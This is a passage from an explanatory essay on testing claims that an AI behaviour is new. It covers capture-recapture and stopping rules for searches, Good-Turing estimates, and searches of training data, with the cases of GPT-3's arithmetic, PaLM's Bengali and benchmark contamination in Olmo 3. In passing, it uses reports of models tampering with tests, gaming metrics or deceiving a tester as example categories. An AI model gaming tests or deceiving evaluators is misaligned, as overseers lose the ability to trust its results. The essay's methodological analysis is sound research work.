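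Whichever seeds they choose, searchers must settle on a method before testing it on them. If they check which of the 20 seeds the search missed, add the missing keywords and run it again, the search will probably improve. But a new score of 20 out of 20 is very little evidence of how much of the record the search covers, because they have fitted the method to those seeds. They need new seeds to measure the improved search.

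### Comparing two searches

If nobody has a good set of known cases, two searches can each be checked against the other's results. Suppose search A finds 40 cases of some broad kind of behaviour, search B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. A has found 24 of B's 30 cases, or 80%. If B's cases are a fair sample of all cases, A's coverage is also about 80%, which puts the total at about 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together, the searches have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different cases, so they have missed about 4, and their combined coverage is about 92%.

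Ecologists call this capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the numbers in each catch and *m* for the number in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

It tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it fails altogether when nothing appears in both catches. Chapman's version corrects most of this:

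*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

In the example, the estimated total is 49.8 cases. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 45 to 55. Since 46 cases are already known, the searches may have missed none or as many as nine.

Searchers cannot apply capture-recapture directly to a behaviour that neither search found. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives zero divided by zero. Chapman's formula gives (1 × 1)/1 − 1 = 0, but it would give the same result if neither search had looked at anything, so the zero is not evidence that no precedents exist. Searchers have to count a broader category of cases, such as all reports of models tampering with tests, and then assume that a report of the specific behaviour would have been about as easy to find as the others.

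They must also assume that the two searches miss things independently, and this assumption fails in a way that favours claims of novelty. Suppose that 100 cases exist but only 50 are in a database that both searches use. A finds 40 of the 50 and B finds 30. Their misses within the database are independent, so both find 24 of the same cases. These three counts match the example above, so the searchers can't distinguish the two situations from the counts alone. They will again estimate a total of 50 cases and a combined coverage of 0.92, but the true coverage is 0.46.

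Separate searches often share sources. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that of 200 recent reviews, 97% had searched the medical database MEDLINE and 61% had searched another, Embase, but only 10% had used Google Scholar. Two teams working independently would probably both have missed a study that isn't in MEDLINE. Two chatbots asked to look for a precedent would likely also miss the same sources if both rely on the same web index.

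In 1998, Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated the size of the indexable web from the overlap between six search engines. They recognized that their figure was a lower limit because the engines tended to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others produced an estimate about 2.5 times as large, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026). An engine's estimated share of the web would shrink by the same factor.

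Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how bad the problem can get, using runs in which the true number of actions was known. In each run, software replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, which took over 300 actions in all. Theodoro interrupted the delivery of two separate logs at the same time, so that they tended to lose the same actions. The 95% interval estimated from these two logs contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which lost actions for other reasons, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. A third record that shared the same outages would presumably have helped much less.

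Other errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* reports three sources of breast cancer cases: a laboratory registry, a screening programme and a list of patients discussed at team meetings. The three possible pairs gave estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766 cases. The highest came from screening and team meetings, and a comparison with the registry showed that a case on one of these two lists was less likely than average to be on the other. This reduces the overlap between the lists, which makes the total look too large and the coverage too small. Combining the two lists and comparing them with the registry gave an estimate of about 803.

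Mistaken matches also raise the estimate, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. In Takamatsu and colleagues' study, about 18% of the simple text matcher's proposed matches to other files were false. Combining the matcher's list with the complete index gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number of uses. The true number was 74,660, but the 95% interval ran from 90,654 to 91,930. An interval like this accounts only for chance variation, so a narrow one is no evidence that the assumptions hold.

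A third search helps detect dependence between the other two, as it did with the cancer cases. Statisticians can then fit models that allow certain pairs of lists to overlap more or less than they would by chance. But they must always assume something about what all three lists miss, and as Theodoro notes, they cannot use the data to test that assumption.

Capture-recapture estimates can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* (Friedrich, Groll and colleagues, 2022) describes how Rücker and colleagues used the method to estimate how many articles two medical reviews had missed. For a review on keeping bile duct stents open, a hand-selected model gave 82 missing articles (95% interval 52 to 128), while a model built automatically from the same data gave 127 (86 to 186). For a review on sickle cell disease, the two figures were 140 and 188.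 Friedrich and colleagues consider the automatic procedure more robust, but nobody knows the true number of missing articles in either case. A claimant who reports a single coverage figure from capture-recapture should at least say how much it changes under another reasonable model.

### Knowing when to stop reading

Systematic reviewers, who try to collect every study on a medical or scientific question, face a similar problem. A database search may give them thousands of titles and abstracts. Software uses their decisions to move the most promising unread records to the top, so most of the relevant ones appear early. Eventually, reading further seems pointless, and the reviewers need a rule for when they can stop.

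Many reviewers stop after a long run of irrelevant records, say 50. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen point out in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (2020) that such a run suggests the share of relevant records among the rest is low, but a low share of a large number can still be many records. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, a reviewer who stops with 100 left misses 2, and one who stops with 5,000 left misses 100.

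They propose a test instead. The reviewers choose a target coverage, usually 95%, and read in ranked order for a while. They then draw unread records at random and test the hypothesis that they are still below the target. Let *r* be the number of relevant records they found before drawing at random, *k* the number they have found since, and *t* the target. If they are below the target, the unread records must have contained at least

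*K* = ⌊(*r* + *k*)/*t* − *r* + 1⌋

relevant ones when the random draws began (the brackets mean rounding down). The reviewers then calculate the probability of finding *k* or fewer in their random sample if there were exactly *K*. This probability follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, like cards from a pack. Once it falls below 5%, they can reject the hypothesis and stop.

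In one of the test collections, the reviewers would have found 45 relevant records with 5,029 still unread. The formula gives *K* = 3. If three of the unread records were relevant, the probability that *n* random draws would miss them all is about (1 − *n*/5,029)³, which falls below 5% after about 3,180 draws, or 63% of the unread records. In another collection, the hypothesis to reject was that at least 13 of 3,369 unread records were relevant. About 690 draws without a find would be enough there, because random draws are much less likely to miss 13 relevant records than three.

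For an empty search, *r* and *k* are both zero, so *K* is 1 whatever the target. The probability of missing a single relevant record in *n* random draws from *U* unread ones is 1 − *n*/*U*, so getting it down to 5% means reading 95% of them. A cleverer design wouldn't reduce the reading much, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a lower limit on it. Suppose an audit wrongly rules out a missed item at most 5% of the time, and succeeds at least 95% of the time when the search has missed nothing. To rule out even one missed item, it must inspect at least 90% of the excluded records on average.

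The test is more useful for a broader class of behaviour, such as models tampering with tests. Suppose a claimant can show that a search found 95% of the reports of such tampering in some collection, and that none of them matches the behaviour in question. This supports novelty in the same way as a good score on seeded items, and it depends on the same assumption, that any unknown precedent would be no harder to recognize than the other reports.

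Most stopping rules have done poorly in later evaluations. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue that a rule should let the user set a target coverage, give a reliable confidence level for having reached it, and have no settings that the user could choose well only by knowing the answer. The rule of stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row meets none of these requirements. In an earlier test that they cite, the worst 5% of runs with this rule found at most 53% of the relevant records.

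Repke and colleagues compared 15 methods on records from 81 completed reviews and other relevance judgments, so they already knew which records were relevant. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records found 34% of the relevant ones on average. Only the hypergeometric test never stopped before reaching its target, but reviewers using it would have gone on to read, on average, between 23% and 37% of the records that remained after they reached the target. Müller-Hansen co-authored both the comparison and the hypergeometric test, so an independent repetition would be useful, though the code and simulation data are public.

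In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated screenings of five collections to test three simpler stopping rules that don't use the hypergeometric test. None of the rules reliably found every relevant study. Estimating the number of relevant studies from an initial sample, and stopping once that many had turned up, worked in 2% of the simulations. In one collection, the run of irrelevant records between two relevant ones could be as long as 61% of the collection, so a long run of irrelevant results doesn't show that there is nothing more to find.

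These tests have two limits when applied to claims of novelty. First, Repke and colleagues left out collections in which fewer than 1% of the records were relevant, and precedents for a particular AI behaviour are usually much rarer than that. The hypergeometric test would still be valid for such rare records, but it would save little work. Second, all these rules apply only to records that a database search has already returned. If that search returned 80% of the relevant records and the reviewers then found 95% of those, they found 76% of the relevant records overall.

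*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticizes current stopping rules because they count relevant documents without considering what each contains or what the screening is for. This criticism applies especially to searches for a precedent. A reviewer estimating an average effect may get nearly the same result after missing one trial out of 50, but a person looking for a precedent can find 49 reports of similar behaviour and still reach the wrong conclusion because they missed the fiftieth.

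### Counting the kinds that appear only once

The measurements so far concern how well a search finds the cases in a collection, but a claimant may also want to know how many kinds of behaviour the collection lacks. Suppose someone sorts 200 reports of AI misbehaviour into kinds, and 30 of the kinds appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next report has a 30/200, or 15%, chance of being of a kind not yet in the collection.

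The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but Good later forgot the details. One way to see why it works is to imagine each of the 200 reports in turn as the last to arrive. That report would have been of a new kind if and only if it was the only one of its kind. This is true of 30 of the 200, so 15% of the possible last reports would have been new.

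*Forking* (2026) states the result, which can be derived as follows. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a report is of kind *i*. After *n* reports, the probability that the next one is of an unseen kind is, on average, the sum over all kinds of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, because kind *i* must be absent *n* times and then appear. In *n* + 1 reports, kind *i* appears exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* + 1 gives the same sum. The probability that the next report is of an unseen kind therefore equals the expected share of reports whose kind appears exactly once, except that the share is taken over *n* + 1 reports instead of *n*, which hardly matters in a large collection.

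A high figure means that absence from the collection is weak evidence that a behaviour is new. If 15% of incoming reports are of kinds that the collection lacks, a behaviour that isn't in it could easily have happened before. A low figure is harder to interpret because it is the combined share of all the unseen kinds, and there may be a great many of them, each very rare. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare. Statisticians estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his surviving works. Each would be so rare that together they would make up only a small part of any newly discovered play.

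Another formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds by adding *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), an estimate of the unseen kinds, to the number already seen. Here *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. When almost everything in a sample appears only once, most of the source is still unseen. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system that had to estimate how many useful documents a source held and at first assumed 100. Its samples contained 391 different documents, 336 of them seen once and 51 twice, so the estimate became 391 + 336²/(2 × 51), or about 1,498.

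The results of both formulas depend heavily on the level of description. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the formulas to samples of language model output, and points out that treating paraphrases as separate kinds increases the number of kinds seen once and so exaggerates how much is unseen. Similarly, if the sorter of the 200 reports splits "deceived a tester" according to the lie the model told, 30 kinds seen once might become 90, and the estimate would rise from 15% to 45%. With a fine enough description, every report is unique and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is relevant to a claim of novelty only if the sorter used the same level of description as the claim.

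The method also assumes that the cases are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states this assumption when it reviews the estimate's guarantees. Reports of AI behaviour rarely meet it. A famous incident leads to many imitations and repeated accounts, which make the collection look more complete than it is, while journalists' preference for odd stories makes it look less complete. Each new model can also do things that earlier ones couldn't, so an estimate based on last year's reports may be out of date.

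### Cases that no search can reach

Capture-recapture estimates only the number of cases that at least one of the searches could have found. A case that none of them could find doesn't change the overlap or the estimate. Takamatsu and colleagues ran into this problem with Lean, where some uses arise only when the computer processes the file and are not named in the text. Their most careful text matcher missed 40,949 of 74,660 uses in other files. They could not tell how many of the missed uses a better text search would have caught and how many no text search could find. They knew how many the matcher had missed only because they had the compiled index.

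Much of the AI behaviour that a search misses was never written down. A user who sees a chatbot do something strange usually closes the window without recording it. Neither seeded items nor random draws from a collection of documents can account for these cases, because both include only what somebody recorded.

Companies also keep records that outsiders can't search, such as internal test results and logs of conversations. Even for published material, *What has preclinical systematic review ever done for us?* notes that no search engine gives access to everything, and that databases differ in subjects, periods and indexing. It adds that their owners may change them without saying so. A coverage estimate from last year may therefore no longer hold, even for the same query on the same site.

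Unfamiliar wording is the only gap that searchers can partly close, because they can reword their seeds and queries. But they can only try the words that they think of or that a rewording program generates. An engineer who described a model "gaming the metric" in 2018 may have seen what a researcher now calls "reward hacking", and a searcher who knows both phrases can find the report. If the engineer wrote only that "the agent found a bug in the simulator", the searcher may never connect the report with the behaviour, even though the report is public and searchable.

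## Searching the training data

When the comparison record is a model's training data, cases that nobody wrote down don't matter, because the model cannot have learned from them. The developer has everything the model did learn from on file and can, in principle, search all of it. The searcher still has to decide what would count as a precedent, and the results in two early cases depended on that choice.

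### GPT-3's sums

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 only to predict text, but with some worked examples in the prompt, it got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. To check whether it had memorized the answers, Brown, Mann and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), searched its training data for the test problems. They looked for each problem in two forms, for example "437 + 291 =" and "437 plus 291", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions.

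GPT-3 answered about 1,604 of the additions correctly. If it had memorized all of those, they must all have been in the training data in some form, yet the search found only 17, or about 1%. So memorization can be the main explanation only if the search missed about 99 of every 100 sums that were there. It would certainly have missed some, such as "437+291=728" typed without spaces, or a column of figures in somebody's accounts. But there are about 800,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and it is hard to believe that people had written out most of them somewhere. Running the search on sums known to be in the data would have measured the share it could find.

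GPT-3's mistakes were further evidence that it was calculating sums rather than recalling them. It often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people make when they work out a sum.

*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) describes GPT-3 correctly adding 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999. They guessed that GPT-3 was remembering examples, because the first sum is a well-known pattern that probably appears on many web pages and the second is not.

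The two findings are compatible. GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, so it may have relied entirely on memory for eight-digit ones. A model can also do something between looking up a table and following a general method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned the general rules of addition that the researchers expected of a model that adds well. The search looked only for particular sums. Many web pages explain how to add, so addition itself was not new to GPT-3.

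### PaLM's Bengali

On April 16, 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed a Google AI program answering questions in Bengali. The Daily Beast quoted the correspondent, Scott Pelley, as telling viewers that the program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) quoted James Manyika, a Google executive, as adding that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". Pelley, not Manyika, claimed that Google had not trained the program on Bengali.

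The program was PaLM, a language model that Google had presented a year earlier. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali among the training languages. BuzzFeed News reported from the paper that Bengali made up 0.026% of the data, while The Daily Beast put it at roughly 194 million tokens. The two figures are close, since 0.026% of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens is about 203 million. Though a tiny share of the data, this is as much text as hundreds of novels.

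Google had made a narrower claim at its 2022 conference, where its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". After the broadcast, a Google spokesman told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said the company had not trained PaLM to translate and the model had learned to do so on its own.

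A month later, Briakou, Cherry and Foster published *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), which describes a search of PaLM's training data for translations. Two of the three worked at Google. They labeled the language of each token with a program and kept the passages that mixed English with another language. They split these into sentences and compared their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find sentences that translated each other. They found more than 30 million translation pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 for Bengali. In two places, the label "Bengali:" came right before a translation, which is how researchers usually ask a model for one.

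These counts come from automatic tools, and the researchers checked only a sample of 100 English-French passages by hand, so the Bengali figure could be quite inaccurate. But Pichai had said "never", which would be true only if all 43,046 pairs were mistakes. The search also covered only whole sentences paired with English, so it missed any translations of single words and phrases.

| Claim about PaLM | What its training data contained |
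|---|---|
| Google had not trained it on Bengali (Pelley) | About 200 million tokens of Bengali |
| It had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English (Pichai) | About 43,000 apparent pairs |
| Google had not trained it to translate (the spokesman) | Translations that were there by accident |

The last claim still stands, but only because it is about what Google intended, and no search of the data could refute that. Manyika's claim has a different problem. As the linguist Emily Bender pointed out at the time, it is unclear what translating "all of Bengali" means or how anyone would test it.

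### How overlap searches work

The simplest way to search training data is to look for shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI used 13-grams to look for GPT-3's test items in its training data. A program lists every run of 13 words in a test item, does the same for each training document, and flags any document that shares a run with the item. Much shorter runs would flag too many documents, because unrelated texts often share a few words in a row but rarely share 13. However, changing a single word can be enough to make the search miss a copy. A 25-word question contains 13 of these runs, all of which include its thirteenth word, so a copy that differs only in that word shares no run with the question.

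A suffix array lets people search for phrases of any length. It lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find them, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats, which takes about 42 steps for 4.2 trillion tokens. The search tool infini-gram works this way. OLMoTrace builds on it to mark the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data.

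If a search of a complete suffix array finds no match for a sentence, that exact sentence is almost certainly not in the training data. The coverage is close to 1, apart from differences in spacing and formatting. But the same search will miss the sentence's content if someone expressed it in other words.

Searching for content requires embeddings. Developers train an embedding model to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

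cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|)

The cosine between two embedding vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The searcher embeds the test item and all the training texts, then retrieves the texts whose vectors have the highest cosines with the test item's vector. Two texts on the same subject can score highly without having the same content, so a person or a language model then judges whether each retrieved text matches the test item.

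A search like this can miss a precedent by failing to retrieve it or by retrieving it and misjudging it, so its coverage is the share of precedents it retrieves multiplied by the share of those it judges correctly.

### Semantic duplicates in an open training set

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran an embedding search on the training data of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. They embedded all the data from the later training stages and a random 1% of the much larger pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They then looked for semantic duplicates of items from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (simple Python tasks) and CodeForces (harder problems from programming competitions).

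For each test item, they took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of each of five datasets, measured by cosine similarity. One Gemini model judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate of the test item, and a stronger one rechecked the pairs it had flagged. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. If they had checked only the closest match for each CodeForces problem, the CodeForces figure would have been 28.4%.

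They used a broad matching rule, counting a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs they classified, the two problems looked different but had the same underlying algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its "duplicate" is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. These are the same problem if each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1. Someone claiming that a model had found a new algorithm should accept the list problem as a precedent, but someone claiming only that the model had solved a new puzzle about binary strings need not.

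The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It did worse when the test item was a special case of the training text, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

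The evidence of duplication is convincing for MBPP, because about 40% of the candidates sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, far more than a false-match rate of about 5% could explain. The evidence is less certain for CodeForces. With 468 problems and up to 500 candidates for each, the judge may have read as many as 234,000 pairs, and one false match in every 200 would be enough to produce all 1,150 confirmed duplicates. The judge accepted none of the 46 CodeForces pairs of the two least similar kinds in the hand-labelled sample, but by the rule of three its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as 6.5%. The second check presumably removed many false matches, and at least the 15% or so of confirmed pairs that were also nearly word for word must be real duplicates.

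They also found exact copies. One of Olmo 3's later training sets contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. An ordinary string search of that dataset would have found the copies. The team has since fixed the error.

### What an empty 13-gram search is worth

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested the methods that developers use to remove test items from training data. GPT-3's 13-gram method caught 0.10% of the MBPP duplicate pairs and 6.09% of the CodeForces pairs. Together, all the methods they tried, including those that the developers of GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 had described, caught only 0.57% and 10.87%. Every method named in the nine model releases they surveyed compares strings, though the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check without describing it.

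Suppose there is a 70% chance that the training data contains a semantic duplicate of some problem, and a 13-gram search finds none. The updating rule lowers the 70% to 69% if coverage is 0.0609, and leaves it at 70%, to the nearest percent, if coverage is 0.0010. On these figures, a developer who reports a clean 13-gram search gives readers almost no evidence about whether the problem was new to the model.

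The figures may be too low, however, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data with a method that begins with 13-gram matches, which may have removed pairs that 13-grams would have caught. When Spiesberger and colleagues reran that method, it caught 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs. It should have caught almost none if the team had already filtered all the data against CodeForces, so the earlier filtering probably made little difference there. It may have made a large difference for MBPP. Even if the filter had already removed another 1,150 CodeForces pairs, as many as remained, 13-grams would have caught about 1,220 of the 2,300, a coverage of 0.53.

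A second problem is that these percentages are of pairs rather than test items, although one duplicate is enough to show that an item isn't new. The 1,150 CodeForces pairs belong to about 355 problems, or about three pairs per problem. The 13-gram method found about 70 of the pairs, so it found duplicates for at most about 70 problems, or 20%.

| Assumption about the 13-gram search | Coverage | Chance of a duplicate after an empty search, starting from 0.70 |
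|---|---|---|
| It catches what it caught of the MBPP pairs | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| It catches what it caught of the CodeForces pairs | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Every CodeForces pair it caught belongs to a different problem | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Earlier filtering had already removed half of the CodeForces pairs | 0.53 | 0.52 |

MBPP items have many more duplicates each, but how many is unclear. In one place, Spiesberger and colleagues put it at tens to a hundred per item, which would give the 13-gram method at most about a 10% chance of catching at least one of an item's duplicates. Elsewhere they estimate that 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP item. That would be 140,000 duplicates across the 350 million texts they searched, and even a method that catches one in a thousand would almost certainly find some, unless the duplicates it can catch all belong to a few items. The smaller estimate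 probably includes only the pairs that the judge read.

So a crude search may be good enough for a task as common as sorting a list, but people rarely claim that a model was the first to do something so common. For a behaviour with only a few precedents, the CodeForces rows are the better guide, and in all of them a duplicate remains more likely than not.

### When a match does not explain the behaviour

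Even when a search finds a match, the model might have behaved the same way without it. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by finetuning Olmo 3, or training it further on a small set of examples. They split each benchmark in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. They also tried training it on the closest non-duplicate texts in the corpus. One of the benchmarks was MuSR, which contains reasoning problems told as long stories and for which they had also searched the corpus. They used its 250 murder mysteries. The table shows the model's accuracy on the half with no duplicates in the finetuning data.

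| Finetuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates of the other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0–87.9 | 28.4–36.8 | 53.6 |
| Closest texts that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

Training on similar texts that were not duplicates gave little or no improvement, and on ZebraLogic it made the model worse. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough. This supports a strict matching rule, since a text that merely shares the subject is probably not where the behaviour came from.

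The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The corpus contained nothing much like the MuSR mysteries (the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4), so the MuSR comparison hardly tests the idea. On MBPP, semantic duplicates beat similar texts by 4.8 points, but each figure has a standard error of about 3.5, so the difference could be due to chance.

The MuSR results also show that an empty search can be misleading. The model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries that had no duplicates in its finetuning data, because it had trained on duplicates of other mysteries from the same benchmark. A search for precedents of one of the unseen mysteries would have correctly found nothing, even though much of the model's success came from its training data. The model did not improve on a second set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had learned something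 specific to MuSR. However, it scored close to chance on that set, so a broader improvement might not have shown up there.

A further experiment used a level of contamination that the researchers considered realistic. They put four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained on a clean set. The evidence from Olmo 3 is weak, because there was no difference after five passes and part of the gap after ten came from the clean model getting worse. The two Qwen models, from Alibaba, showed the effect after both five and ten passes. Olmo 3's own training data contained no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows that contamination can raise scores but doesn't show that it raised any published MuSR score.

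Whether a match explains a behaviour depends on what the model would have done without that match. To investigate this, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt, removing those passages lowered the score of a model with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 12.5 to 5.1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

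The larger model therefore depended less on the translations. It scored 17.3 even after the researchers had removed almost all non-English text, although it could then translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet, and some foreign text had probably slipped past the filter. The experiment doesn't show whether PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would have learned to translate Bengali without the 43,046 pairs, because Bengali was in a group of languages that neither of these smaller models could translate usefully. The training data shows that Pichai's claim was wrong, but it is still unknown whether the pairs taught PaLM to translate Bengali.

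### Measuring how new a text is

Instead of looking for a precedent, some researchers score how far a model's output is from anything in its training data. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, did this with infini-gram. For each word, the tool takes the longest run of preceding words that appears anywhere in the data and calculates how often that word came next:

*P*(word) = (times the run appears followed by the word) / (times the run appears)

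If a run of words appears 50 times in the training data and a particular word follows it 5 times, the probability *P* of that word after the run is 0.1. A phrase's perplexity combines these probabilities across its words, and is high if the phrase continues in ways that are rare in the data.

They then asked 26 professional writers to judge phrases from magazine fiction and from stories by AI models, collecting 8,618 judgments. The writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative, meaning that it was original, made sense and suited the context, if it had a higher perplexity. But they judged phrases in the quarter with the highest perplexity not creative about 91% of the time. One phrase with a high perplexity, by GPT-5, was "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the phrases the writers found creative had a below-average perplexity. In text by the two open models tested,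 phrases with a higher perplexity were also less likely to suit their context, while in the human stories perplexity made no difference to this. A high novelty score may therefore only show that a model wrote something odd.

Another weakness of scores based on matching words is that longer passages almost always look new, since hardly any long passage appears twice. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, use embeddings instead. They define the novelty of an output *y* as its distance from the nearest document *d* in the training data *C*:

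min over *d* in *C* of (1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*)))

where φ(*y*) is the embedding of *y*. In practice, they retrieve the 100 closest passages, cut both these and the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, and compare the pieces with a second, more precise model. They then divide each similarity score by the median score for human writing that isn't in the training data. This last step matters because new human writing also resembles a large training set. A result of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the training data as a typical piece of such human writing, and a higher result means that it is closer.

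They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. SmolLM models that continued a human text scored about 1. Models given almost no prompt stayed closer to their training data, and the larger SmolLM2 models generally stayed closer than the smaller ones.

One of Davydov and colleagues' examples is the question of what happens if you swallow gum. The basic version of a SmolLM2 model answered that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, so its answer was very close to something in the data. The version trained to follow instructions warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51, well on the novel side. The researchers counted both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the second answer may be novel partly because it is misleading.

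These scores are useful for comparing models over many outputs, but they can't support a claim that one particular output is new. Davydov and colleagues themselves warn against using them to make claims about where a text came from. A score also gives readers nothing to check, whereas they can read a retrieved document and decide whether it is a precedent.

### When the training data is secret

Most people who want to check a claim about a leading model cannot search its training data, but developers sometimes publish a summary of it. In the Bengali case, the decisive evidence had been in a public paper for a year, so the developer's documentation is worth reading before trying anything more elaborate.

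An open training set such as Olmo 3's can substitute for a secret one. If the open set contains a precedent from the public web, the secret set probably does too, though the developer may have filtered it out. Finding no precedent is much less informative. Spiesberger and colleagues note that leading developers train on far more text than the team searched, and that many now generate reworded copies of existing material. Both practices make it more likely that the secret set contains a duplicate that the open set lacks.

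Outsiders can also test the model itself. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) examined whether GPT-3 could reason by analogy. The researchers asked it to describe the kind of letter puzzle they were using and to give examples. For published problem sets, they gave it the first half of an analogy to see whether it would recite the rest. They found no sign that it knew the material. Reciting the missing half of a distinctive problem would have been good evidence that the problem was in GPT-3's training data, but failing to recite it is much weaker evidence that the model had seen nothing similar. The models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on reworded mysteries did better on the originals without having seen the original text.

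Statistical tests called membership inference have a similar limit. They check whether a particular document was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Davydov and colleagues point out that this is different from checking whether the information was there in some other form.

A stronger approach is to write new test items, as the GPT-3 researchers did for their letter puzzles. The model cannot have seen those exact puzzles, but the researchers acknowledged that web pages discuss others of the same type. New items rule out memorized answers but not a method learned from similar puzzles. Altering a familiar item can show whether the model memorized the answer or learned a method. GPT-3 gave the same answer to a sum after one of its numbers lost a digit, which indicated memorization.

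Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which it scores well above chance. If a new model improves on the first benchmark but not on the second, it has probably learned something specific to the first. Improvement on both is harder to interpret, because contamination with one benchmark can look like a general improvement. Training on duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo 3's score on another set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

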